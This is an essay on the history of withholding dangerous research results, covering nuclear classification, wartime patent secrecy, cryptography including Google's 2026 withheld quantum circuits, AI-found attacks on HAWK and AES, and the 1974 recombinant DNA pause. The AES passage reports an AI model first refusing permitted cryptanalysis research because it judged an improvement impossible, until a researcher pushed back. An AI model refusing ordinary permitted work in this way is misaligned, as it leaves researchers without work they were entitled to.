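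Knowledge about how to produce fissile material was therefore more useful to a new nuclear power than knowledge about the bomb. The history of the gas centrifuge shows how that knowledge spread. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving the gas at the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Jesse Beams, a member of Breit's fission subcommittee, separated isotopes this way during the war but never obtained useful quantities.

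Soviet forces captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, and in 1946 sent him to a laboratory on the Black Sea to design centrifuges. By Bernstein's account, he had never seen one before. His eventual design was orders of magnitude more efficient than its predecessors. The Soviet authorities released him in 1956. At a meeting in the Netherlands the following year, he realised that his machine was far better than anything on display, and he joined the industry.

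In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission had permitted four companies to do private research on centrifuges. In the mid-to-late 1960s it asked them to stop, and they did. The government could restrict American firms, but it could not control a design that Zippe had brought out of the Soviet Union in his memory. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Dutch industry, and his network later supplied Iran. The centrifuges Iran has used to enrich uranium are modified versions of Zippe's.

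Engineering knowledge leaks too, but more slowly. Anyone could read in a textbook that spinning separates heavy gas from light, whereas building thousands of centrifuges that withstand the speed requires drawings, special parts and people who have done it before, all of which governments can watch for.

The United States also deliberately shared some of its production knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened reactor technology to American industry and to friendly countries so that they could build power stations. It changed the test for releasing information from whether release would harm national security to whether it posed an "undue risk". *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* notes that experts generally accepted that a country with reactors would gain the ability to make weapons, and that Congress went ahead anyway, relying on inspections to prevent misuse. The reactors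 were arguably more useful to a new nuclear power than the weapons design that Groves would not let nine academics describe in 1946.

### What patent secrecy cost inventors

Most of the inventions the government kept secret during the war had nothing to do with atomic energy. In July 1940, as Breit's committee was starting work, Congress allowed the Patent Office to keep any invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Reviewers from four agencies checked the applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for a secrecy order. An inventor who received an order got no patent, had no right of appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for talking about the invention.

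Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to measure the downsides of secrecy. The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 of them, affecting about one application in 25, in fields such as radar and synthetic rubber. Gross traced 8,475 of the affected applications from agency records and found that 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because they stayed secret long after the war.

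He could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, since officials had picked out the more important inventions. But the government lifted nearly all the orders on one day, 30 November 1945. An application from 1940 might therefore have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross took the gap in later citations between secret and ordinary patents in the same field and year, and compared the gaps:

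effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − ordinary, filed in 1945) − (secret − ordinary, filed in 1940).

A citation here means that a later patent lists the earlier one as related work, which is a rough sign that others built on it.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did others build on secret inventions? | Later citations, for firms without war research contracts | Secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940 |
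| Did affected firms change direction? | Patents before and after the war, by the share of a firm's wartime applications under secrecy orders | Heavily affected firms were more likely to leave the field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960 |
| Did secret inventions reach customers? | New chemical terms from patent titles, in five Du Pont catalogues | Almost no terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, with no difference by 1949 |
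| Did the secrecy hold? | New words from patent titles, in other patents and in books | Words from secret patents spread only from 1945 |

The citation result could be misleading if officials had become more selective as the war went on, because the later secret patents would then have been better. Gross found no sign of this. He also found no effect on firms' citations of their own earlier patents, as one would expect if secrecy was the cause, since a firm knows about its own inventions.

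Firms with war research contracts suffered no measurable loss of citations. They had a government customer and could ask permission to share an invention with their suppliers. Secrecy hurt outsiders, particularly small firms, who had to keep quiet about their inventions and had nobody to sell them to. Secrecy apparently does less harm when the people bound by it can still talk to one another, which was also the reasoning behind Oppenheimer's colloquium.

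The last row of the table is the best quantitative evidence that classification can work. It shows that new technical language stayed out of print until the orders ended, but it cannot show whether a foreign spy had read the files.

Congress made the system permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which officials later also used against cryptographers. Orders are now much rarer. Gross counts 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) matched inventions under the Act with similar ones that stayed public, and found much less follow-on invention for the secret ones, even after the orders ended. The secret inventions may have differed in ways the data do not record, so Gross's study, which uses the sudden end of the wartime orders, is stronger. Both studies found a loss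 under very different conditions, which makes the finding more credible.

### Mistakes inside the project and ignorance outside it

Secrecy also stops people from correcting each other. In December 1945 Leo Szilard told the Senate that compartmentalisation had kept American scientists from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. He thought they should have known this in the autumn of 1940 and, if they had, would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. British scientists, who were not compartmentalised, worked it out and told the Americans in 1941.

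Szilard's claim is too strong. He dated the start of compartmentalisation in America to November 1940, but Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had already made their calculation in Britain early that year. The evidence of harm from individual secretiveness is better. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, failed to circulate an early draft of the British findings, and Breit kept research on fast neutrons to himself. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* concludes that the two men together probably delayed the American project significantly. Breit left the project in May 1942, partly because he thought its Chicago laboratory was careless about security.

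Szilard's other example is more convincing. The Navy had developed a way of enriching uranium by heating it as a liquid, and Groves knew in December 1942 that a pilot plant was running. The Manhattan Project did not adopt the method until 1944 and, according to Szilard, only after at least two scientists broke the rules to pass on what they knew. An Army representative said the resulting plant shortened the war by a week.

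After the war, secrecy also cut Americans off from foreign work. The United States classified its research on controlled fusion, the attempt to get power from the reaction that drives the hydrogen bomb, until 1958. When American, British and Soviet scientists compared results in Geneva that year, Bernstein recalls, the Russians had more to teach the Americans than the other way round. Classification also made it harder to establish who had an idea first. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner applied for patents on fusion with lasers and learned that weapons scientists had already had similar ideas. Because their work was secret, he could argue that he had been first.

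People could suffer merely for having been close to secret information. Robert Vought had worked on the Pennsylvania book as a graduate student. At a hearing on his security clearance in late 1948, the Atomic Energy Commission counted the book against him, although its authors had cut everything Groves wanted removed.

Classification's effect on public debate is harder to measure. In the late 1950s, critics accused the American government of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence to the contrary, but the party in power could not use it to defend itself because it was classified. Officials sometimes found secrecy convenient for reasons unrelated to any enemy. Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's deputy, said in 1950 that a project like theirs needed a degree of secrecy that was "essential to avoid interference" and possible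 only in wartime.

Judge Warren did not think citizens needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. He was probably right, but the editors of *The Progressive* wanted to show that the secrecy was ineffective, and they could hardly do that without publishing a supposed secret.

### The arguments for openness and for classification

The scientists who founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They reasoned that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature, so secrecy would delay them only slightly while badly harming American science. Because the Soviet scientists had worked from a stolen design, their 1949 bomb test was weaker evidence for this argument than it seemed.

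Niels Bohr argued against secrecy on political grounds. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before they used it, because he feared that secrecy between allies would lead to an arms race. Neither agreed. In an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, he called for all countries to give each other free access to information. The Allies' mistaken fear of a German bomb supports part of his case, since German secrecy had kept them from seeing how small the German effort was. But such openness would have required Stalin's consent, which Bohr had no way to get. By 1945 Stalin also already knew from his spies that the bomb existed and that his allies had kept it from him.

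The best argument for classification is Warren's point that a court can lift an unjustified ban, but nobody can take back a published weapon design. This is persuasive when secrecy will keep the information from the people who would misuse it. Without that condition, the argument would justify suppressing anything that somebody describes as catastrophic, including facts other governments already have.

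Some of the government's own advisers concluded that it classified far too much. In late 1969, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a Task Force on Secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. The task force found that classification was most worthwhile close to design and production, for things like detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and much less so for research. It thought the government could classify perhaps 90 per cent less scientific and technical information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* quotes the task force's view that the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, even if no other country followed, but that this was not practical at the time.

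American policy on isotope separation already followed the task force's distinction in one respect. Since the late 1960s, researchers have been able to study new separation methods openly until a method shows a "reasonable potential" for producing useful amounts of bomb material, when it becomes secret. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified some privately generated information about a laser process called SILEX. This was the first such decision under rules that require the Secretary or the deputy to make it personally and in writing.

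## Have cryptographers been able to withhold dangerous results?

Cryptographers have kept a few important results secret for years, mostly when hardly anyone outside government worked on the subject. IBM knew a powerful method of attacking codes by 1974, but it and the US National Security Agency (NSA) held the method back, and no outsider published it until 1990. In March 2026 Google announced a quantum attack on widely used cryptography that needs fewer computing resources than earlier ones. It withheld the details, but a researcher in France published an equivalent attack two months later. In the decades between these two cases, the NSA quarrelled with academic cryptographers over publication and settled for inviting them to send it their papers.

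### Two secrets from the 1970s

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the early 1970s, it did all the cryptographic research in the United States, according to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*. The National Bureau of Standards then asked the public to propose a standard way to encrypt data and got only one serious response, from IBM. The government adopted IBM's design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

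By 1974 the IBM team developing the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew of a method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the results differ, which can reveal the secret key. The team designed DES to resist this attack. The government published the whole algorithm, but nobody published the reasons for its design, because they would have revealed the method. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that this decision followed discussions with the NSA. The method worked against many ciphers, and disclosing it would have weakened the American lead over other countries in cryptography.

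Academics found the method in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. By then the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir were investigating the full method. Sean Murphy published it in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. The method had stayed secret from academics for about sixteen years. Foreign intelligence agencies may have found it sooner and kept it to themselves.

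IBM could use what it knew without publishing it, by building a stronger cipher. The team gave up credit for discovering the attack first, and the method is now known by Biham and Shamir's name for it instead of IBM's, the "T attack". The secrecy did more harm to other people. Many suspected that it concealed a deliberate weakness in DES, when it concealed a defence against the attack. That defence protected DES users, but the designers of other ciphers, apparently including FEAL's, had no warning. This suited an agency that wanted to read foreign messages, but it left the people who relied on those ciphers less secure.

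The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept its work on public-key cryptography secret. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. James Ellis of GCHQ proposed the idea in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea in 1976. The next year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found essentially the same scheme as Cocks, now called RSA.

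GCHQ's staff kept quiet about their work on public-key cryptography for 27 years, until the agency acknowledged it in 1997, but the idea stayed secret for only six. The NSA, which had regarded the technique as classified, accepted that Diffie and Hellman had reached it without access to secret material. Public-key cryptography may have become public sooner than differential cryptanalysis because more people had a reason to look for it. Businesses were starting to link their computers and needed a way to exchange keys with strangers, whereas a new method of attack interested only the few people who studied how to break ciphers.

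### The NSA and the universities

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, was preparing a symposium with several papers on cryptography. One of its members, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn that presenting them might break the Arms Export Control Act. American law treated military cryptography as a munition. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that export rules could apply even to a talk given inside the United States, because foreigners might hear it and that could count as an export.

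Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative. The society held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support, and the government took no action. Mitchel Wallerstein gives this account in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a study for the National Academies.

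The government did act against two inventions, using the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later, the Patent Office told him he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked to anyone but federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. The NSA explained that the danger from the scrambler was "less severe than originally perceived", according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

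The NSA had more influence over researchers through funding than through the law. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, had agreed in 1977 to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals, but reserved the right to ignore objections that came without reasons. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the probable results of two proposals, from Adleman and Rivest, would seriously harm national security. He suggested that they discuss funding with the NSA instead. The NSF funded both projects. It required Adleman to report any results that might need classification and to wait up to sixty days for a decision before publishing them. MIT objected to this wording for Rivest's grant and negotiated a different version. MIT already sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA, though it sent them to other experts at the same time.

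Inman also asked for talks with the universities and warned that he might otherwise seek new legislation. The American Council on Education formed a Public Cryptography Study Group of nine people, including university researchers and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered compulsory prepublication review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would return them promptly with any requests and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or comply with the agency's requests.

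Davida was the only one to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge of actual systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

Mitchel Wallerstein writes that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and considered two of them sensitive, and that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988), counts 35 papers by 1982 and also reports two requests for changes. By the time she wrote, authors had submitted more than 500. The NSA would no longer give exact figures but said it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had withheld work at its request.

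The NSA made few requests, which helps explain why academics tolerated the scheme but also suggests that it concealed little. The agency's main worry was that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published. But a journal's referees would receive such a paper at the same time as the agency, and its author could refuse any request. The scheme did make it easier for the NSA to follow its competitors' work, as Landau points out, because they sent it their papers.

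The review later fell out of use. It is unclear exactly when or why, but most likely the field grew too large for it. In 1982 cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than a hundred papers a year. The NSA already expected private companies to draw many more people into the field. As they did, a growing share of researchers would have had no connection with the agency and no reason to ask its opinion.

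The US government could do little about results that were already circulating, as a 1987 secrecy order shows. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that identified them. They lectured about it in Israel, Europe and the United States in the summer of 1986, and applied for an American patent. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office ordered them to keep the method secret and to warn every American they had told. The government withdrew the order after scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, which apparently intervened on the researchers' behalf. Their method was a kind of zero-knowledge proof, the technique Google used in 2026 to announce a result while withholding it.

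### Google withholds its circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. It relies on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in any practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve it using Shor's algorithm, but nobody has yet built one. Researchers estimate how large it would have to be by designing quantum circuits, the sequences of operations it would perform. The resources a circuit needs depend largely on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it uses. Logical qubits are units of error-corrected memory, each made of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations that mostly determine the running time.

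On 31 March 2026 Google Quantum AI announced two new circuits for attacking elliptic curve cryptography. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) calculated that the complete attack would need no more than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest earlier gate count was about 200 million. They estimated that either circuit could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier requirement. With half the work done in advance, the machine could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it was recorded.

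The same team had previously published its circuits in full. This time it argued that detailed designs could help attackers, but that the people who run vulnerable systems still needed estimates of the computing resources an attack would need, because too high an estimate would encourage them to wait. Security researchers commonly withhold the details of a flaw until those responsible for the system have had time to fix it, and the team thought a flaw this hard to fix justified withholding them for longer. It also worried that unsupported claims could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so it needed a way to support its numbers. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) write that Google consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to adopt the same method.

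A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that a statement is true without telling them why. Suppose you claim to have coloured a complicated map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. You cover every region, and a sceptic chooses two neighbours to uncover. If their colours differ, you cover the map again, swap the colours (all the reds become yellow, for example) and let the sceptic choose again. If you were lying, the sceptic would almost certainly catch you after enough rounds. But because the colours keep changing, the sceptic never learns how to colour the map.

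Google's proof was about a computer program that took the secret circuit as its input. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. A proof can show that the program ran and produced 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's program ran the circuit on 9,024 random test cases, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates. It generated the test cases from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, which made it hard for the team to choose easy ones.

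The program tested only one step, called point addition, which accounts for most of the cost of Shor's algorithm. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, sets out how the cost of the whole attack follows from it. If one point addition takes T Toffoli gates, then

total gates ≈ 28 × (T + 3 × 2¹⁶),

where the last term covers looking up values calculated in advance. Google proved that it had a circuit with T no higher than 2.7 million and another with T no higher than 2.1 million. These give totals of about 81 and 64 million, within the limits it had announced.

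About two weeks after the announcement, Google's software accepted a proof from Trail of Bits for a circuit that supposedly used no Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than either of Google's circuits. The company had exploited mistakes in the checking program that let it hide gates from the count and use operations that a quantum computer cannot perform. It found the mistakes only because Google had published the program. Google corrected them, and a note on the revised paper by Babbush and colleagues acknowledges the bug. The paper's estimates were unaffected, but for two weeks the proof had been weaker evidence than it appeared. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming tools and the people who write them.

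### Rediscovery in two months

In early June, André Schrottenloher of the University of Rennes published a design that uses about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and roughly 10 per cent fewer gates. He also released the code, following what he called the practice of earlier work, and did not take up the debate over disclosure.

An open contest then further reduced the resources required. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred people working with AI agents competed to improve a circuit for point addition, each building on the others' published results. Justin Drake, one of the organisers, also co-wrote the Google paper.

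| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Design published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March 2026) | 1,175 | 2.7 | No |
| Google, fewer gates (March 2026) | 1,425 | 2.1 | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June 2026) | 1,192 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June 2026) | 1,446 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for the full attack (September 2026) | 1,162 | 1.7 | Yes |

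The last row counts the lookup of stored values, which the other rows leave out, so the table understates the improvement. But Long and colleagues tested their circuits only on samples and had not assembled a complete attack. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) was citing designs for the complete attack that needed 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates, well under half of Google's lower figure.

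Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the original improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher on the day the design appeared. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, says that he had wanted to publish openly and that the proof was a compromise after others objected. The team did not expect the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, it had published a more efficient way to do multiplication for a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of point addition, and Schrottenloher applied the published method to it, as any reader of the earlier paper could have done.

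Gidney would expect the method to fail even without such clues, for three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number working on a question by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. His example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Finally, the proof reveals who has the secret, so a government or criminal would know whom to coerce. He thinks the benefits were negligible and concludes, "We should just publish openly."

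Gidney's opinion carries weight because he is criticising his own team's decision. The two months are weaker evidence, since the team had already published the key idea. They show how hard it is to keep a result secret when the same people have published related work that shares its parts, but not how long a secret without such clues would last. The contest supports his point about attention, but somebody who favours withholding could also cite it, because open publication quickly reduced the resources the attack needed. Participants made some of their largest gains by adopting the method that Google's earlier paper had introduced and Schrottenloher had adapted.

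This probably helped attackers very little, because they still had no machine to run it on. Any organisation able to build one could presumably also hire people to design circuits, and would have years to do so. Google's secrecy would have mattered most if a quantum computer had already existed, which is also when Gidney's worry about coercion would have been most serious.

### Frisch and Peierls, or decades of publishing?

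The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that researchers would at some point stop publishing estimates of the resources needed to break real codes, and he thought that point might already have passed. He compared these researchers to Frisch and Peierls, who kept their 1940 bomb calculation secret although Frisch had published openly on fission the year before.

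Aaronson thought of Frisch and Peierls again when he got early word of Google's result. The cryptographers and security experts he most respected strongly rejected the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that "the answer is that you publish." If publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, they said, perhaps those people needed to be frightened. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson reports their answer without quite endorsing it, though he doubted that the secret would last once other groups knew a smaller circuit existed.

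The cryptographers have the better argument here, because the potential victims can protect themselves. Someone who learns that elliptic-curve cryptography will fail sooner than expected can switch to quantum-resistant methods, which the US government has already standardised. The switch takes years, so an early warning is valuable. In 1940, by contrast, nobody could have made a city safer by learning how little uranium-235 a bomb needed.

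The comparison also fits Google's decision poorly. Frisch and Peierls kept secret an estimate that would persuade a government to try building a bomb, whereas Google published its estimate and kept the method secret. If the estimate is what persuades governments and criminals that an attack is worth preparing for, Google disclosed the part that the physicists had tried hardest to conceal. It did so deliberately, because the same estimate also persuades people to defend themselves.

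Not everyone can respond to a warning, however. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoins are dormant, many because their owners have lost the private keys. Those owners cannot move their coins to a safer system, so a better attack only makes the coins easier to steal.

### Attacks found by AI

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, this time in full. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that is meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had reached the third round of a US government competition for new standards, after two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours to find a way to halve HAWK's effective key size, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut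 the expected work of finding a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

The other result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES and now protects much of the world's data. AES-128 encrypts a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. The model made the best known attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which nobody could collect, and it does not work on the full cipher.

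Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a short period of secrecy before publication. The company notified HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government and industry. It then released both papers, code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES.

Defenders stood to gain from this openness because nobody yet depended on HAWK. The competition exists to find flaws while governments and companies can still choose something else. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security but remove much of its advantage over its rivals. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, the government might have made HAWK a standard, and anyone who found the same flaw later could have used it against real systems. The designers of DES, by contrast, had already protected their own cipher, so their silence mainly preserved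 an advantage over other people's ciphers.

Publication also let outside experts check the work. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Anthropic's experience with AES also supports Gidney's point about knowing that a solution exists. At first the model refused to look for a better attack because it considered one impossible. The researcher replied that models give up on such problems too easily, and the model rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas. Anyone using a similar model on AES can now tell it that an improvement was possible.

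Neither attack threatened a system in use, and Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people rely on. Delaying publication while operators replace the broken method would be easier to justify than Google's secrecy, because an attacker with ordinary computers could use the result at once. But each of Anthropic's attacks cost only about $100,000 to find, so a company that found such a break would have to assume that anyone with a comparable model could soon find it too. The delay would therefore have to be short, even though replacing a widely used cipher can take years.

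## Have biologists been able to hold back dangerous research?

Biologists have been better at pausing experiments than at keeping results secret. In 1974 molecular biologists put off two kinds of genetic engineering until they had agreed on safety rules. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu, but it withdrew the request about three months later and both papers appeared. Another group of researchers withheld the genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin, which probably delayed the discovery that an existing treatment worked. Some biologists now favour tiered access, in which applicants must pass a check before they see the sensitive parts of a paper.

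### The pause of 1974

In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, about an experiment Berg was planning with DNA from SV40, a virus that could cause tumours in hamsters. Pollack feared that the DNA would get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but talked to colleagues and gave up the experiment a few months later. Cobb describes the episode in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025). Berg went on with a related experiment that interested him more and contributed to his 1980 Nobel Prize, so he lost little by giving up the first one.

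By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, so Berg's caution alone no longer made much difference. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The Academy turned to Berg. He and ten others, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the new methods, signed *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter that *Science* printed on 26 July.

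The letter asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as bacterial plasmids. The letter called for careful thought, but no ban, on a third type that used animal DNA. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee on the risks, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

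Time's *Doomsday* compared the ban to the physicists' appeal of 1939 and found no similar attempt at self-policing in between. This overlooks the Reference Committee of 1940, which had worked. The comparison also obscures that the physicists wanted to continue their experiments in secret, while Berg's group wanted to stop certain experiments and discuss them openly.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg makes the same claim in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004). The letter set up no inspections, so the claim can only mean that nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

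The small size of the field helped. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, recalls that "a very tiny number of people" did this work. The pause was also narrow, and scientists could end it at a planned meeting. Because it applied to everyone at once, a laboratory that complied did not expect its rivals to get ahead. The signatories were also delaying their own work, not only other people's.

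### How safety rules replaced the pause

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in late February 1975, seven months after the letter. About 150 people came, including lawyers and 16 journalists. The lawyers warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, less sympathetic outsiders would. Alex Capron, who was there, remembers scientists queuing for the payphone during breaks, mostly to tell colleagues at home about the advances they had just heard of.

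The participants decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. Low-risk work also required safety cabinets and a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. Moderate-risk work needed gloves, laboratories kept at negative pressure and bacteria that grew poorly outside the laboratory. For high-risk work, researchers would work behind airlocks and shower before leaving.

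Using the weakened bacteria was the meeting's most useful idea. If an organism cannot survive outside the laboratory, an escape matters much less, and safety depends less on everyone following procedure. The participants agreed to give improved strains freely to any investigator who wanted them. They continued to defer a few experiments, including work with genes from highly dangerous organisms, because no available containment seemed good enough.

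NIH issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in July 1976. They required the second grade of weakened *E. coli* to be so feeble that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who ignored the rules, so restraint that had begun as a voluntary pause was now a condition of funding. Congress never passed a law on the subject.

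The guidelines included a procedure for amending them, and within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. Berg writes that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. This makes Asilomar a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The scientists gave up a few months of work and could then do nearly everything they had wanted to do. The dangers they feared never proved real enough to require anyone to abandon a valuable line of research permanently.

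### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled biological weapons off the agenda in his opening remarks, although he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against making altered microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left its statement out. Baltimore explained that the participants were split, and that some had argued the issue was a philosophical question about the right to free inquiry. In the last session, several people tried to add that certain experiments were too dangerous ever to perform. Berg came up with a milder wording, that some experiments should not be done with the containment "available today", and it passed with few dissenters.

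Berg later defended the narrow agenda, arguing that the meeting was short, that the immediate question was whether planned experiments were safe, and that weapons and the other ethical problems were still far in the future. He was wrong about weapons, though he could not have known it. Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had already started a programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA before the conference.

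A statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting, but it continued the programme. Baltimore learned only afterwards, from an official at the American arms control agency, that the treaty already covered new biological weapons. Matthew Meselson of Harvard, an expert on bacterial genetics and biological warfare, could probably have told the participants, but he was not there. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, contrast the meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty, which states made. Scientists could set safety rules for their own laboratories but had no such control over a military programme.

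Other critics object to who took part. Science for the People, a left-wing group opposed to genetic engineering, sent a document that the organiser Sydney Brenner said "most people just read and threw away". None of its members attended. One of them, Jonathan King, said that putting a single left-winger among 150 scientists would have been a set-up. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy thinks the conference taught scientists that only technical experts should guide the rules and that physical risks mattered most. They were therefore unprepared for later disputes over genetically modified crops, in which farmers and governments in poorer countries raised questions about ownership and economics.

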